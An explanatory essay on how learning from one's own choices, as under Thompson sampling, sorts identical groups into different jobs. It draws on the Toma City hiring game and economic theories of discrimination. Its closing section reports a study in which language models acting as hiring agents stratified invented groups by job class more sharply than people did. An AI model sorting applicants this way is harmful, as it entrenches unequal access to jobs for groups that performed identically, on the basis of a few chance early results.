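# Is it unjust when a selection rule segregates identical groups?

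## Statistical discrimination and the case of identical groups

Statistical discrimination occurs when someone who hands out jobs, loans or school places treats people differently by group because group membership seems to be evidence about them, rather than out of dislike for the group. Economists have studied it since the early 1970s, mostly in labour markets. More recently, psychologists and computer scientists have asked how such treatment can arise between identical groups.

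Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025), in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, built a hiring game with identical groups for online volunteers. The player advises the mayor of the fictional Toma City, home to four invented peoples, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. Forty vacancies open one at a time, in twenty kinds of work that range from doctor and lawyer to childcare aide and janitor. For each vacancy the player picks a member of one group, learns at once whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if so. Every candidate has a 90 per cent chance of success in every job, but the player does not know this. One player, Participant 153, gave most of the high-status, high-trust jobs, such as doctor, to Aimas, and most of the low-status, low-trust jobs, such as janitor, to Rekus. This player then rated Aimas as warm and competent and Rekus as neither.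 Players varied a good deal, and not all of them sorted the groups so neatly.

If Aimas are a city's doctors and Rekus its janitors only because of who happened to do well early on, it is disputable whether the city is unjust or the Rekus are merely unlucky. One answer is that a selector who chooses optimally on accurate beliefs wrongs no one. The consultant bears the Rekus no ill will, each Aima doctor was as good a choice as any other candidate, and when four people apply for one post, three must go without. The opposing answer is that the choices can be unjust as a series, whatever the selector believes, because each successful Aima doctor makes the next one more likely and the Rekus become more entrenched as janitors for reasons that have nothing to do with them. Toma City does not fit the first answer well, since Participant 153's beliefs about Rekus were false, so that answer needs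 cases in which the selector is right about the groups.

A "selector" is the person, firm or system that chooses. A "selection rule" is any procedure, human or automatic, for deciding who gets a position based on what the selector knows about the candidates.

### Learning from one's own choices

The consultant sees only how the people who are hired perform. If no Reku ever becomes a doctor, the consultant gets no evidence about how Rekus perform as doctors. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. In Toma City, the groups correspond to the machines. Having several jobs complicates the problem, because a consultant who has seen an Aima do well as a doctor may expect Aimas to do well as veterinarians too.

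A selector in this position has to divide choices between exploration, trying a less known option to learn about it, and exploitation, repeating the option that has done best so far. Thompson sampling is a well-known rule for balancing the two. Under this rule, the selector chooses each option with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. If the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that Aimas are the best doctors, the selector picks an Aima 70 per cent of the time. A choice is locally optimal if it best serves the selector's own aim at that moment, given the available evidence. A selector who makes only locally optimal choices may never learn something worth knowing.

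The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected loss from the choices made, compared with always making the best choice. If the best option succeeds at rate μ* and the option chosen in round t succeeds at rate μ(t), then regret over T rounds is the expected value of

[μ* − μ(1)] + [μ* − μ(2)] + … + [μ* − μ(T)].

In Toma City every term is zero. The expected number of successes is 0.9 × 40, or 36, whatever the consultant does, so sorting the groups has no advantage over mixing them. When Bai and colleagues call exploration costly, they mean that a consultant who doesn't know this sees a risk in switching from a group that has done well to one with no record.

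That feature is not shared by every case of identical groups. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models firms that learn from one another's hires, with workers who differ in skill within each group. A firm that neglects a group sometimes passes over the best applicant, so statistical discrimination between identical groups is inefficient as well as unfair in the model. A critic of Toma City can't object on grounds of inefficiency.

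### Dislike, and inference from the group

The older economic account, set out in Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), traces discrimination to dislike, which it treats as a preference people will pay to satisfy. According to the encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Taste For*, an employer, coworker or customer has a taste for discrimination if he or she would pay to keep a social or psychological distance from members of a group. Someone who gives up income to stay close to a group practises nepotism. Discrimination is costly to both sides. Where it has lowered black workers' wages, an employer who refuses to hire them must pay more for white workers with similar qualifications, as Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* explains.

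In Toma City, a consultant who disliked Rekus could keep them out of medicine without losing anything, and the forty hires would look the same as those of a consultant who had stuck with what worked. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by inventing the groups, so that no player belonged to one or had any history with it. Researchers who study real employers cannot do that. The review *Race Discrimination*, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, found substantial evidence of discrimination in labour markets and criminal justice, but little knowledge of how much it contributes to the disparities there.

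Statistical discrimination can produce unequal treatment without any such taste. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, describe it as the use of a visible trait, such as race or sex, as a proxy for something relevant that the selector cannot see. Economists usually trace the idea to Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973), but Fang and Moro point out that Phelps and Arrow attribute inequality to different sources.

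Phelps began with groups that differ. An employer sees a worker's group and a test score, which equals the worker's true skill plus a random error. The best estimate of skill is then a weighted average:

estimated skill = w × score + (1 − w) × group average.

The weight w is the variance of skill divided by the sum of the variances of skill and error, so the group average counts for more when the test is unreliable. Suppose w is 0.5 and two applicants both score 70, one from a group that averages 60 and the other from a group that averages 50. The employer's estimates are 65 and 60, and in a competitive market wages follow the estimates. Applicants with the same score can also get different estimates when both groups average 50, if the test is more reliable for one group. If w is 0.8 for one group and 0.5 for the other, applicants who score 70 get estimates of 66 and 60, while those who score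 30 get 34 and 40. The less reliable test therefore lowers pay for a group's strong members and raises it for its weak ones, but average pay is the same in both groups.

Average outcomes stop being equal once jobs are scarce. Fang and Moro report a 1996 model by Cornell and Welch in which jobs go to the candidates employers rate highest, who come disproportionately from the group that employers can assess more accurately. As the number of candidates per job rises, the probability that this group fills every job approaches one.

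Arrow assumed no initial difference of either kind. In his model, employers see race for free, must pay to find out whether a worker is skilled, and start with a belief about how common skill is in each group. Workers decide whether to acquire the skill, and the cost of acquiring it has the same distribution in both groups. A firm pays r to test a candidate for skilled work and pays the wage only if the candidate passes. If a skilled worker produces f and a share π of the group is skilled, the firm breaks even when π × (f − wage) = r, so the break-even wage is f − r/π.

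Suppose, for illustration, that f is 100 and r is 20. The skilled wage is then 75 for a group in which 80 per cent are skilled and 50 for a group in which 40 per cent are. If 80 per cent of people would train for a wage of 75 but only 40 per cent for a wage of 50, either situation can persist. Employers' beliefs are correct in both, and no single worker or firm gains by acting differently. A belief that becomes or stays true because selectors act on it is called self-confirming. Later economists, including Coate and Loury, developed this idea into fuller models of hiring.

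Arrow's approach does not determine which group ends up with the low wage. Fang and Moro observe that most theories of this type explain why inequality persists and attribute its origin to history. In Toma City, the inequality begins with a few early successes that could as easily have gone to another group. The consultant does not fit Phelps's account, because the groups do not differ at the start. He does not fit Arrow's either, because the belief that Rekus are incompetent never comes true, and their success rate stays at 90 per cent throughout. *Race Discrimination* covers recent work on "invalid" statistical discrimination, a term that suits a selector who treats group membership as evidence when it is not.

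### Three meanings of "identical"

In its plain sense, "identical groups" means that, before any selection takes place, members of each group are equally likely to succeed in every position. Individuals within each group can still differ widely. One in ten Reku would fail as a doctor, and so would one in ten Aima.

Two groups may succeed equally often overall but not when compared on the same CV, because the same letter of recommendation may mean different things depending on who it describes. Komiyama and Noda treat workers as symmetric before hiring, but have firms learn to read each group's CVs separately. They cite evidence that referees write systematically different letters for women and men applying for medical faculty posts. A firm that ignores group in such a market misreads some applicants. Groups can also be equal given the same CV but unequal before selection. For example, accountants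 with the same credential may perform equally well whatever their group, while one group holds the credential far more often.

The two cases also differ in whether the groups stay equal after selection. In the Toma City game they do, because under its rules no number of rejections lowers a Reku's chance of success. Arrow's workers start equal but become unequal, because the group employers expect less of has less reason to train. Real careers are probably closer to Arrow's model in this respect, since people who work as doctors get better at it. Much of the moral dispute depends on this difference. Once the groups are unequal, a selector who prefers an Aima can truthfully claim to be choosing the better candidate. A critic will reply that the Aima is better because of earlier selectors' choices.

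### Segregation, stratification and exclusion

Sorting need not leave anyone worse off in pay or rank. Arrow (1971), in *Some Models of Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, described employers who weigh wages against the proportion of white workers in the firm. The model implies separate workforces with equal wages; Arrow thought the separation matched observation but the equal wages did not. Segregation is this kind of separation, in which the groups' positions may be equally good. If all the cardiologists in Toma City were Aimas and all the surgeons were Rekus, the city would be segregated, and a complaint would have to be about the separation itself.

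Stratification occurs when groups are sorted into positions of unequal worth, as when Aimas become doctors and Rekus janitors. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and found that they sorted groups even more sharply than people did. The game's forty jobs fall evenly into four classes by the warmth and competence that people associate with them. If a selector reserved one class for each group, every group would hold ten jobs, and an auditor who counted only hires would find perfect equality and miss the stratification.

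Exclusion means that a group gets no position at all. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) used an earlier version of the game in which the player chooses a helper for a small business forty times. That version has only one kind of position, so a group that the player neglects has no other kind to fill.

### Harm, wrong and injustice

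A harm leaves a person worse off than they would otherwise have been. A wrong is a failure to treat someone as one should, and it gives that person a complaint against whoever failed them. Injustice in a city or a labour market is a fault in how it distributes positions and prospects. People may have a claim to have that fault corrected even if nobody has wronged them.

The three can easily occur separately. A Reku who loses a doctor's post to an Aima is worse off than if the consultant had chosen the Reku, but not every applicant could get the post. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, accepts that when many applicants look equally good and there is one job, those who miss out might not object that the employer treated them unfairly. A person can also be wronged without being harmed. A consultant who throws out a Reku's application out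 of contempt wrongs the applicant even if the job would have gone to someone else anyway.

The same chapter contrasts two views of equal opportunity that bear on whether an arrangement can be unjust when no single act in it was wrong. On the narrow view, selectors must treat people alike if they are equally suited to the task. An employer who hires only people with the necessary training is then blameless, even if hiring rates differ between groups. On the broad view, which the chapter associates with the philosopher John Rawls, society must let people of similar ability and ambition achieve similar success. Participant 153's city fails the broad test if the pattern lasts. The consultant may also fail the narrow test, because Aimas and Rekus with the same prospects were treated differently. The consultant's best excuse is ignorance, which more exploration would have reduced.

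Scale also matters. If one employer turned away left-handed applicants, the chapter suggests, we might find it merely arbitrary. If handedness governed access to work, education, credit and housing, it would fix people's standing in society. Many small acts can create such a hierarchy without a formal policy or a few momentous decisions, but forty hires by one consultant are far too few to create one. Bai and colleagues nonetheless write that "locally adaptive, reward-maximizing decision makers" can create unjust systems. Their experiments support the claim that such decision makers create stratified systems, but whether those systems are unjust is a moral question that the experiments cannot settle.

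Whether the city's hiring is fair also depends on when it is judged. Ex ante fairness means equal chances before the outcome is settled, and ex post fairness means equality in what people actually receive. Before the first vacancy opens, each of the four groups has the same chance of becoming the city's doctors, provided that the invented names carry no associations, so the process is fair ex ante, as a lottery is. After thirty-nine hires by a consultant like Participant 153, a Reku who applies to be a doctor has very little chance, and may not have been looking for work when the early hires determined this outcome.

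## How learning from experience sorts identical groups

A little probability theory is enough to work out how fast a Reku's chances shrink when the consultant follows Thompson sampling. Suppose first that all forty vacancies in Toma City are for the same kind of work. The consultant's belief about a group is then a curve over success rates from 0 to 1, which is higher where the true rate seems more likely to be. The standard choice is the Beta distribution, with parameters a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the curve narrows as a + b grows. Beta(1,1) is flat, so a consultant who starts with it for all four groups considers every success rate equally likely and would estimate each group's rate at 50 per cent.

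### Thompson sampling with four groups

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials. In each round the consultant draws one random number from each group's curve and hires from the group with the highest number. The consultant then adds 1 to that group's a if the hire succeeds, or to its b if the hire fails. The other three curves stay the same. Each group's chance of being chosen therefore equals the probability, given the consultant's beliefs, that it is the best group, as the rule requires.

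Suppose that the consultant has hired n Aimas, that all of them succeeded, and that nobody has tried the other groups. The Aima curve is now Beta(n+1, 1), whose height at x is (n+1)xⁿ. If the Aima draw is x, each flat curve gives a smaller number with probability x, and all three do so with probability x³. Averaging over the possible values of x gives the chance that the next job goes to an Aima:

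∫ x³ · (n+1)xⁿ dx = (n+1)/(n+4), with x running from 0 to 1.

The same answer can be reached without calculus. A draw from Beta(n+1, 1) behaves like the highest of n+1 draws from a flat curve, so the consultant is in effect holding a lottery with n+4 tickets, all equally likely to win. The Aimas have n+1 of them, and the other three groups have one each.

The Aimas' chance of getting the next job therefore rises from 0.25 at the start to 0.40 after one success, 0.67 after five and 0.79 after ten. By then each of the other groups has a chance of 0.07, although the consultant has learned nothing about them since the first day.

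A failure has the opposite effect. A group whose single trial failed has the curve Beta(1,2), and the same averaging gives it a 0.10 chance of getting the next job, while each untried group's chance rises to 0.30. A failure lowers a group's chance less when the group has a long record of success. With nine successes and one failure, the Aimas would still get the next job with probability 0.60.

### Why a high success rate makes the selector settle early

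If the true success rate is p, the first group's average chance of being chosen again after one hire is p × 0.40 + (1 − p) × 0.10. This is 0.37 when p is 90 per cent, 0.25 when it is 50 per cent and 0.13 when it is 10 per cent. The first group tried usually becomes the favourite in a city where most people can do the job, but the consultant usually moves on if most people fail. The chance of five successes in a row is 59 per cent when p is 90 per cent, and one in 100,000 when it is 10 per cent.

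The break-even point is 50 per cent because the flat curve has a mean of 50 per cent, which means the consultant expects an untried group to succeed half the time. The first group tried in Toma City generally does better than that. A more optimistic consultant would settle much more slowly. If every group starts from Beta(9,1), which has a mean of 90 per cent, one success raises a group's chance of being picked next only from 0.25 to 0.27. So the consultant settles early only when candidates are good and expectations of untried groups are low.

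Identical groups can end up with very unequal shares even after many rounds. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, worked out what Thompson sampling does with two identical options that always succeed. After n₁ choices of the first and n₂ of the second, the probability of choosing the first next is (n₁+1)/(n₁+n₂+2), so whichever is ahead tends to stay ahead, and every final split is equally likely. Over forty hires from two such groups, one group would get thirty or more of the jobs 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.2 per cent if a coin toss decided each job. If both options always fail, the one tried less is more likely to be chosen next, and the shares converge on half each.

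The proof covers only those two extremes, but in Kalvit and Zeevi's simulations of cases in between, the shares spread out quickly as the success rate rose from zero. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) reports 10,000 simulated runs, each of 10,000 choices between two identical options, in which the shares were also scattered across the whole range from 0 to 1.

In the long run, the imbalance hardly depends on false beliefs. If a selector using Thompson sampling has seen 3,000 successes from one group, 1,000 from another and no failures from either, it estimates their success rates at 99.97 and 99.90 per cent. The first group still has a 75 per cent chance of getting the next job, because Thompson sampling chooses a group according to how likely it is to be better, however small the difference might be.

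A greedy selector always picks the group with the highest estimate and never explores on purpose. If hires succeed 90 per cent of the time and a group's first hire succeeds, there is only a one-in-nine chance that the group's failures will ever catch up with its successes. If they never do, the selector hires from that group for good. The upper-confidence-bound rule does explore on purpose. It adds a bonus to each group's average, which is larger the less often the group has been tried, and picks the group with the highest total. Kalvit and Zeevi proved that identical options end up with equal shares under this rule, though extremely slowly, and they call this property desirable for fairness. So only some ways of learning from one's own choices sort identical groups, and a selector can use one that doesn't.

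### The helper game

Bai et al. (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, asked whether people behave this way. They first simulated 50 Thompson samplers, each making 40 choices among four groups that each had a success rate of 90 per cent. The samplers concentrated on one group and rated it above the rest. Simulated selectors who chose at random spread their choices evenly and ended up with more accurate estimates. When the groups really differed, with success rates of 10, 30, 50 and 90 per cent, the Thompson samplers found the best one and estimated most of the groups accurately. They settled faster when one group had a head start of Beta(10,1), which by the lottery argument gives that group a 77 per cent chance of being chosen first.

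Thompson sampling is not exactly optimal when the number of rounds is fixed in advance. Bai et al. also computed the optimal strategy for the game, and its results were consistent with the sorting, so the pattern is not an artifact of using an approximation.

In Experiment 1, 399 online volunteers played a game in which each ran a small business that needed help. In each of forty rounds, players earned a point, worth one cent, if the person they encountered was helpful. The eight conditions combined three variables: whether the groups were equally helpful, whether players chose whom to ask or the program picked for them, and whether players first read that one group was especially warm and competent. Afterwards, players estimated how many times out of 100 a member of each group would help.

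The relevant comparison is between two conditions with identical groups and no advance information. In one, 55 players chose for themselves, and in the other, 45 players met exactly ten people from each group. Experiment 2, with 2,005 players in all, repeated both conditions and added two in which players watched choices that someone else had made. The true success rate was 90 per cent throughout.

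| Condition | Encounters per group, most to least favoured | Estimated successes per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: player chooses | 22, 10, 7, 5 | 86, 67, 57, 42 |
| Experiment 1: program picks evenly | 10 each | 93, 88, 83, 76 |
| Experiment 2: player chooses | 20, 10, 8, 6 | 84, 72, 62, 52 |
| Experiment 2: player watches another's choices and results | 20, 10, 8, 6 | 89, 75, 65, 54 |
| Experiment 2: player watches another's choices, results shuffled | 20, 10, 8, 6 | 91, 79, 70, 59 |
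| Experiment 2: program picks evenly | 10 each | 90, 84, 77, 68 |

(The uneven counts add up to 44, although each player had 40 encounters. Bai et al. do not explain the discrepancy, so the counts are best read as approximate.)

The players' choices look a lot like Thompson sampling. If every choice succeeded, a Thompson sampler choosing forty times among four groups would, on average, pick its most-chosen group about 21 times and the others about 11, 6 and 2 times. A greedy selector would usually pick one group nearly all forty times. People explored more than that, but many rules of thumb could produce similar averages, so the match doesn't show that anyone was mentally sampling from probability distributions.

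Letting players choose for themselves had a large effect on whom they met. Bai et al. scored how evenly each player's encounters were spread across the groups, from 0 (all with one group) to 0.75 (an even split). Players who chose averaged 0.52 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second, slightly more than one standard deviation below an even split (effect sizes of 1.15 and 1.06).

The effect on beliefs varied more between experiments. In Experiment 1, players who chose whom to meet gave estimates that differed much more between groups than those of players who met every group equally, with an effect size of 1.14. In Experiment 2, the effect size fell to 0.43. The second figure deserves more weight because it comes from about 500 players per condition. Even players who met ten people from each group rated some groups above others, as expected, since ten encounters do not always produce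 nine successes. Uneven samples widened differences that would have existed anyway.

### What yoking showed

A yoked player receives another player's sequence of experiences without having chosen it. Bai et al. used yoking to test whether people become biased because they make the choices and want to think they chose well, or because the evidence they see is lopsided.

Players who saw someone else's choices and results in the original order formed estimates slightly further apart than those of players who chose for themselves, which Bai et al. had not predicted. So a sense of control isn't necessary for stereotypes to form, and someone who watches a lopsided record build up can form the same ones as the person who made the choices.

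The other yoked condition kept the choices in order but shuffled the results. Shuffling breaks the link between a group's early failures and its later neglect, so the neglected groups' records should have been about as good, on average, as the favourite's. The spread in estimates was somewhat smaller than with the original results, but still well above the spread among players who met each group equally often. Based on the standard deviations that Bai et al. report, roughly 70% of the extra spread remained after shuffling. Most of the bias in this experiment therefore seems to come from how rarely players met some groups, and a smaller part from the results when they did.

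### Sorting by type of job

In the helper game, a group can only be more or less favoured. Bai and colleagues built the hiring game, which includes Toma City's doctors and janitors, to explain why stereotypes have more than one dimension. People may see one group as able but cold and another as kind but incompetent, which a single scale from good to bad can't represent.

The new ingredient is generalisation from one job to similar ones. In a preliminary study, 100 raters scored 24 occupations by how American society sees them, and Bai and colleagues kept the twenty that fell clearly into one of four classes. They dropped truck drivers and fashion designers, among others, as ambiguous. In the simulation, each job has two features, status and trust, coded +1 if high and −1 if low. A doctor is (+1, +1), a lawyer (+1, −1), a childcare aide (−1, +1) and a janitor (−1, −1). Each group has two weights,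 which the simulated consultant has to learn, and the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(weight₁ × status + weight₂ × trust)).

Both weights start centred on zero, so every prediction starts at 50 per cent. If an Aima then succeeds as a doctor, the most probable weights both rise to about 0.34. This one success raises the predicted success rate for Aima doctors to 66 per cent and lowers the rate for Aima janitors to 34 per cent, while the rate for Aima lawyers and childcare aides stays at 50 per cent.

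The model's equation is questionable because it has no term for a group that does well at everything. It makes the predictions for doctors and janitors add up to 100 per cent, so the simulated consultant cannot learn that the true figure is 90 per cent for both. Some of the sorting in the simulations is therefore built in, and the evidence for stratification depends more on the human players, who were free to think that Aimas were good at everything.

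The main experiment had 403 players. About half acted as consultants to the mayor, and the rest watched the mayor hire at random. Bai and colleagues measured the spread of hires over the sixteen combinations of group and job class using entropy, which is higher when hires are more evenly spread. An even spread would score 2.77, and giving each class of job entirely to one group would score 1.39. Random hiring averaged 2.65 and the consultants 2.17, about two-fifths of the way from random hiring to complete sorting. The consultants also continued the pattern when asked how many of 100 hypothetical new applicants from each group they would recommend for each job.

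But entropy cannot distinguish stratification from plain favouritism. A consultant who gave all forty jobs to Aimas would also score 1.39. The evidence that consultants sorted groups by type of job comes from individual records, such as Participant 153's, and from how consultants applied what they had learned to other jobs. After finding that Rekus made good custodians, for example, they hired them as cashiers and dishwashers. After the game, consultants rated the groups as more different in warmth and competence than people who had watched random hiring did. That difference was real but smaller than the difference in hiring, as in the helper game.

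A follow-up with 807 players tested whether the reluctance to explore was responsible. One version paid a bonus for hiring from groups the player had seldom hired for that class of job. Another made two of the four groups unavailable in nine rounds out of ten, supposedly because of travel restrictions. The third cut the success rate from 90 to 10 per cent without telling the players. All three made hiring more even, raising entropy from 2.13 to between 2.47 and 2.55, and brought the ratings of the groups closer together. The travel restriction would have spread hires out somewhat whatever players thought, since it removed their favourites. The cut in the success rate is stronger evidence, because nothing else changed, and it supports the arithmetic of early settling. It also had the largest effect on the ratings.

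### Neglect that costs the selector nothing

Regret in Toma City is zero whatever the consultant does, because regret can never exceed the number of rounds times the gap between the best and worst options, and that gap is zero when the groups are identical. Kalvit and Zeevi use this bound in their analysis of small gaps. The number of successes will vary by chance, up or down by about two, whichever groups the consultant hires from.

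The consultant's results therefore show no sign of a problem. An employer who neglects the Rekus does not lose out to competitors, as employers who overlook good workers are sometimes supposed to, because the Rekus are no better than the people already hired. After ten Aima successes, the consultant estimates a 92 per cent chance of success for Aimas and 50 per cent for everyone else, so hiring a Reku seems to sacrifice about two-fifths of a success when it actually sacrifices nothing. A defender of the consultant can say that neglecting the Rekus did not make the hiring worse, and a critic can answer that including them would not have done so either.

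All this assumes that the groups are exactly identical and that nothing else distinguishes candidates. The second assumption does not hold in Komiyama and Noda's model. Small differences between groups are enough to change the result. In one simulation that Bai and colleagues report, one group succeeded about 90 per cent of the time in each class of job and the others about 80 per cent. The simulated consultant gave at least 98 of every 100 jobs in each class to a single group. In three of the four classes it chose a less successful group, losing roughly one success in every ten hires. When the success rates were 90 and 10 per cent, the consultant found the better group every time. A selector who has settled early can't tell from the records whether the neglected groups are equal or slightly better. The selector is therefore in a much weaker position than an observer who knows the true rates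 to claim that neglecting those groups loses nothing.

### Ignorance reported as a judgement

In Experiment 2 of the helper game, players who chose for themselves estimated that their least favoured group would succeed 52 times out of 100, on average, when the true figure was 90. The low estimate may reflect how little they knew about the group. It is very close to 50, the estimate a Thompson sampler starts with and keeps for any group it never tries, and a player who has met only a few Wekis may have little basis for a different number. If players meant it as a judgement of the group, though, it was seriously disparaging.

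A single number can't show how much evidence lies behind it. Russo and colleagues give an example with three options. The selector has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. The second and third options both have an estimate of about 40 per cent. A Thompson sampler, which takes the uncertainty of each estimate into account, picks the third 18 per cent of the time and the second practically never, because the third might still turn out to be the best. A rating of competence on a five-point scale doesn't distinguish an option that is probably mediocre from one that has hardly been tried, so people who act on the rating don't distinguish them either.

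The shuffled condition in Experiment 2 supports this reading. Those players had no systematic reason to think worse of the neglected groups, yet they still put the last one at 59 and the first at 91. Experiment 1 is harder to explain by ignorance alone, because the least favoured group averaged 42, below the neutral 50. Some players had presumably met an early failure and moved on. Others may have taken their own neglect of a group as a sign that it wasn't worth choosing.

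The idea that selectors move on after an early failure is an older one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on a stove lid again, even a cold one. A selector who repeats what works and drops what doesn't will correct an overestimate, because continued use exposes the error, but not an underestimate, because the selector stops trying that option. This creates a bias against alternatives that at first seem worse than they are, especially new and risky ones.

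Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias remains even when a selector samples the less promising option less often instead of avoiding it entirely, and that most learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule end up underestimating an option's value. Careful reasoning from the evidence doesn't prevent this when a learner's earlier choices have determined what evidence they have.

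In the hot stove effect, a group loses its place because of its own bad start. In Toma City, a group can also lose its place without having had a start. Nine in ten hires there succeed, so the Rekus usually fall behind because someone else succeeded. This matters for any complaint they might have, because a Reku who asks what counted against the group may be told that nothing did and that the Aimas were simply first.

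### From the game to real hiring

The players were English-speaking online workers, with an average age of about 40 in the hiring game. Bai and colleagues caution that they may not resemble the managers and officials who make such decisions for a living. The players earned a cent for each success, so they lost almost nothing by choosing badly. The game doesn't show whether people explore less when a bad hire could lose them a client or a promotion, though it would be surprising if they explored more.

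Using invented groups kept existing prejudice out of the results, but it also makes the results' importance harder to judge, because real employers already have beliefs about the groups they hire from. In Experiment 1, players who had read flattering things about one group ended up with estimates even further apart, which suggests that existing beliefs would add to the effect. The experiments do not measure how much real segregation comes from exploration rather than other causes.

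Players also learned immediately and clearly whether each choice had worked, while an employer may wait a year to find out and still not be sure. The game could therefore exaggerate the effect. Denrell and March found that the bias against options with a poor start weakens when learning is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered, but that such learners are more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

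For the question of injustice, the most important limit is that players formed different stereotypes, because the group each player came to favour depended on early luck. A hundred consultants, each with their own favourite, would together hire doctors from all four groups in roughly equal numbers, and a Reku turned away by one could try another. Rekus would end up as janitors across the whole city only if something led the consultants to favour the same groups.

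Several things could lead many selectors to neglect the same group. *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2024) found that learning agents who had to coordinate with one another quickly settled on conventions based on group membership, and that human participants took the resulting differences in behaviour for real differences between the groups. Employers who can see one another's hires, as in Komiyama and Noda's model, may also converge on the same neglected group. Many firms can also hand their hiring to the same language model, which then acts as a single selector.

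## Language models as hiring agents

A language model that hires for many firms affects far more people than one consultant does, so it matters whether such models explore. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving language models the consultant's job in Toma City. They first posted the study in November 2025 and presented it in July 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

The model plays by the same rules as the human players, but in a text conversation. In each round a message names the open job, the model picks one of the four applicants, and the next message gives the result. The model itself doesn't change as it plays, so everything it learns about the groups comes from the transcript, which grows with every round.

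Most of the models played thirty games in which they were asked only for an answer (a direct prompt) and thirty in which they were asked to write out their reasoning first (a chain-of-thought prompt). OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 played with only one kind of prompt because they are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering even when they aren't asked to.

The January 2026 version of the study covers sixteen models, all released by mid-2025. Wu and colleagues treat seven as the frontier models of their families: o3, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 72B. The others are older or smaller relatives, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* lists GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest models tested by the summer, but gives no separate scores for them.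 The scores below come from the January version.

### The stratification index

The entropy score that Bai and colleagues used for human players can't distinguish stratification from plain favouritism. The stratification index does better because it looks at each group's jobs separately. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a group's hires that fall into the four classes of job, the group's entropy is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄),

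where an empty class adds nothing. The entropy is 2 if the hires are spread evenly and 0 if they all fall into one class. The index is 2 minus the entropy, averaged over groups and games, so it runs from 0 for an even spread to 2 for complete confinement.

Suppose ten Aimas find work, seven in the doctors' class, two in the lawyers' and one in the childcare aides'. The three terms are 0.36, 0.46 and 0.33, which makes the entropy 1.16 and the index 0.84. The human players also averaged 0.84.

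| Selector | Stratification index | A split of one group's jobs that gives about this score |
|---|---|---|
| Fair random assignment | 0.25 | 50, 20, 20 and 10 per cent |
| People | 0.84 | 70, 20 and 10 per cent |
| Frontier models, average | 1.39 | 85 and 15 per cent |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 97.5 and 2.5 per cent |

Random assignment scores above zero because a group with only ten or so hires rarely gets an even spread by chance. Among the other frontier models, Claude Sonnet 4 with direct prompts scored 1.79, close to o3, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.41. Qwen 2.5 72B with chain-of-thought prompts scored lowest, at 0.89, about the human level. A second measure compares the groups with one another and runs from 0, if they all do the same mix of work, to 1, if their jobs never overlap. The selectors rank in the same order on this measure: 0.29 for random assignment, 0.56 for people, 0.69 for the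 average frontier model and 0.80 for o3.

The index has its own weakness because it treats a group with a single hire as completely confined. A consultant who gave 37 jobs to Aimas and one to each of the other groups would mostly be showing favouritism, but would score about 1.5 if all four groups count equally, as the formula suggests. The score would be only about 0.15 if each group counts in proportion to its hires, as in Wu and colleagues' proof that the index equals a standard measure of association.

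### Newer and larger models

In every model family that Wu and colleagues compared, the newer or larger models stratified more. With direct prompts, Claude 3 Haiku scored about the same as random assignment, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high. The newer or larger models did better on BBQ, a common test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers single questions. The models that did best on BBQ tended to stratify most in Toma City, so BBQ scores would have been a poor guide for a developer choosing a hiring model.

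Tech Brew reports the same trend for the later models. But the rise may have levelled off, since *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) still lists o3 as the most extreme model in the study.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model draws more precise inferences from past results. A weak model may choose more or less at random, while after an Aima does well as a doctor, a strong one picks an Aima for the next similar job. This is plausible, but the inference is precise only in that it closely follows the record, which is a handful of successes that any group would have had.

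The wording of the game may also contribute to the sorting. The opening message lists the occupations on four lines, one for each class, with a note that jobs may require different kinds of skills. The applicants have no features except their group. A reader could easily take this for a puzzle in which each group has a hidden talent, and a more capable reader would be more likely to do so. The human game used much the same material, so the comparison with people is still fair. But the scores may overstate how sharply the models would sort applicants if nothing in the task suggested a link between groups and jobs.

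### Learned during the game or brought to it

Language models learn from text full of human stereotypes, so a model might sort the groups because of something in its training, such as the sound of the invented names. Wu and colleagues checked this by comparing each group's jobs across separate games. Their consistency measure is 0 if a group always ends up with the same mix of jobs, and it rises as the mix changes from game to game. If every game confined each group to one class of job, chosen at random each time, a group's class would differ between two games three times in four, and the score would be 0.75.

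The models averaged 0.52 and people averaged 0.47. Aimas might be doctors in one game and janitors in the next, so much of the pattern must come from early results within each game.

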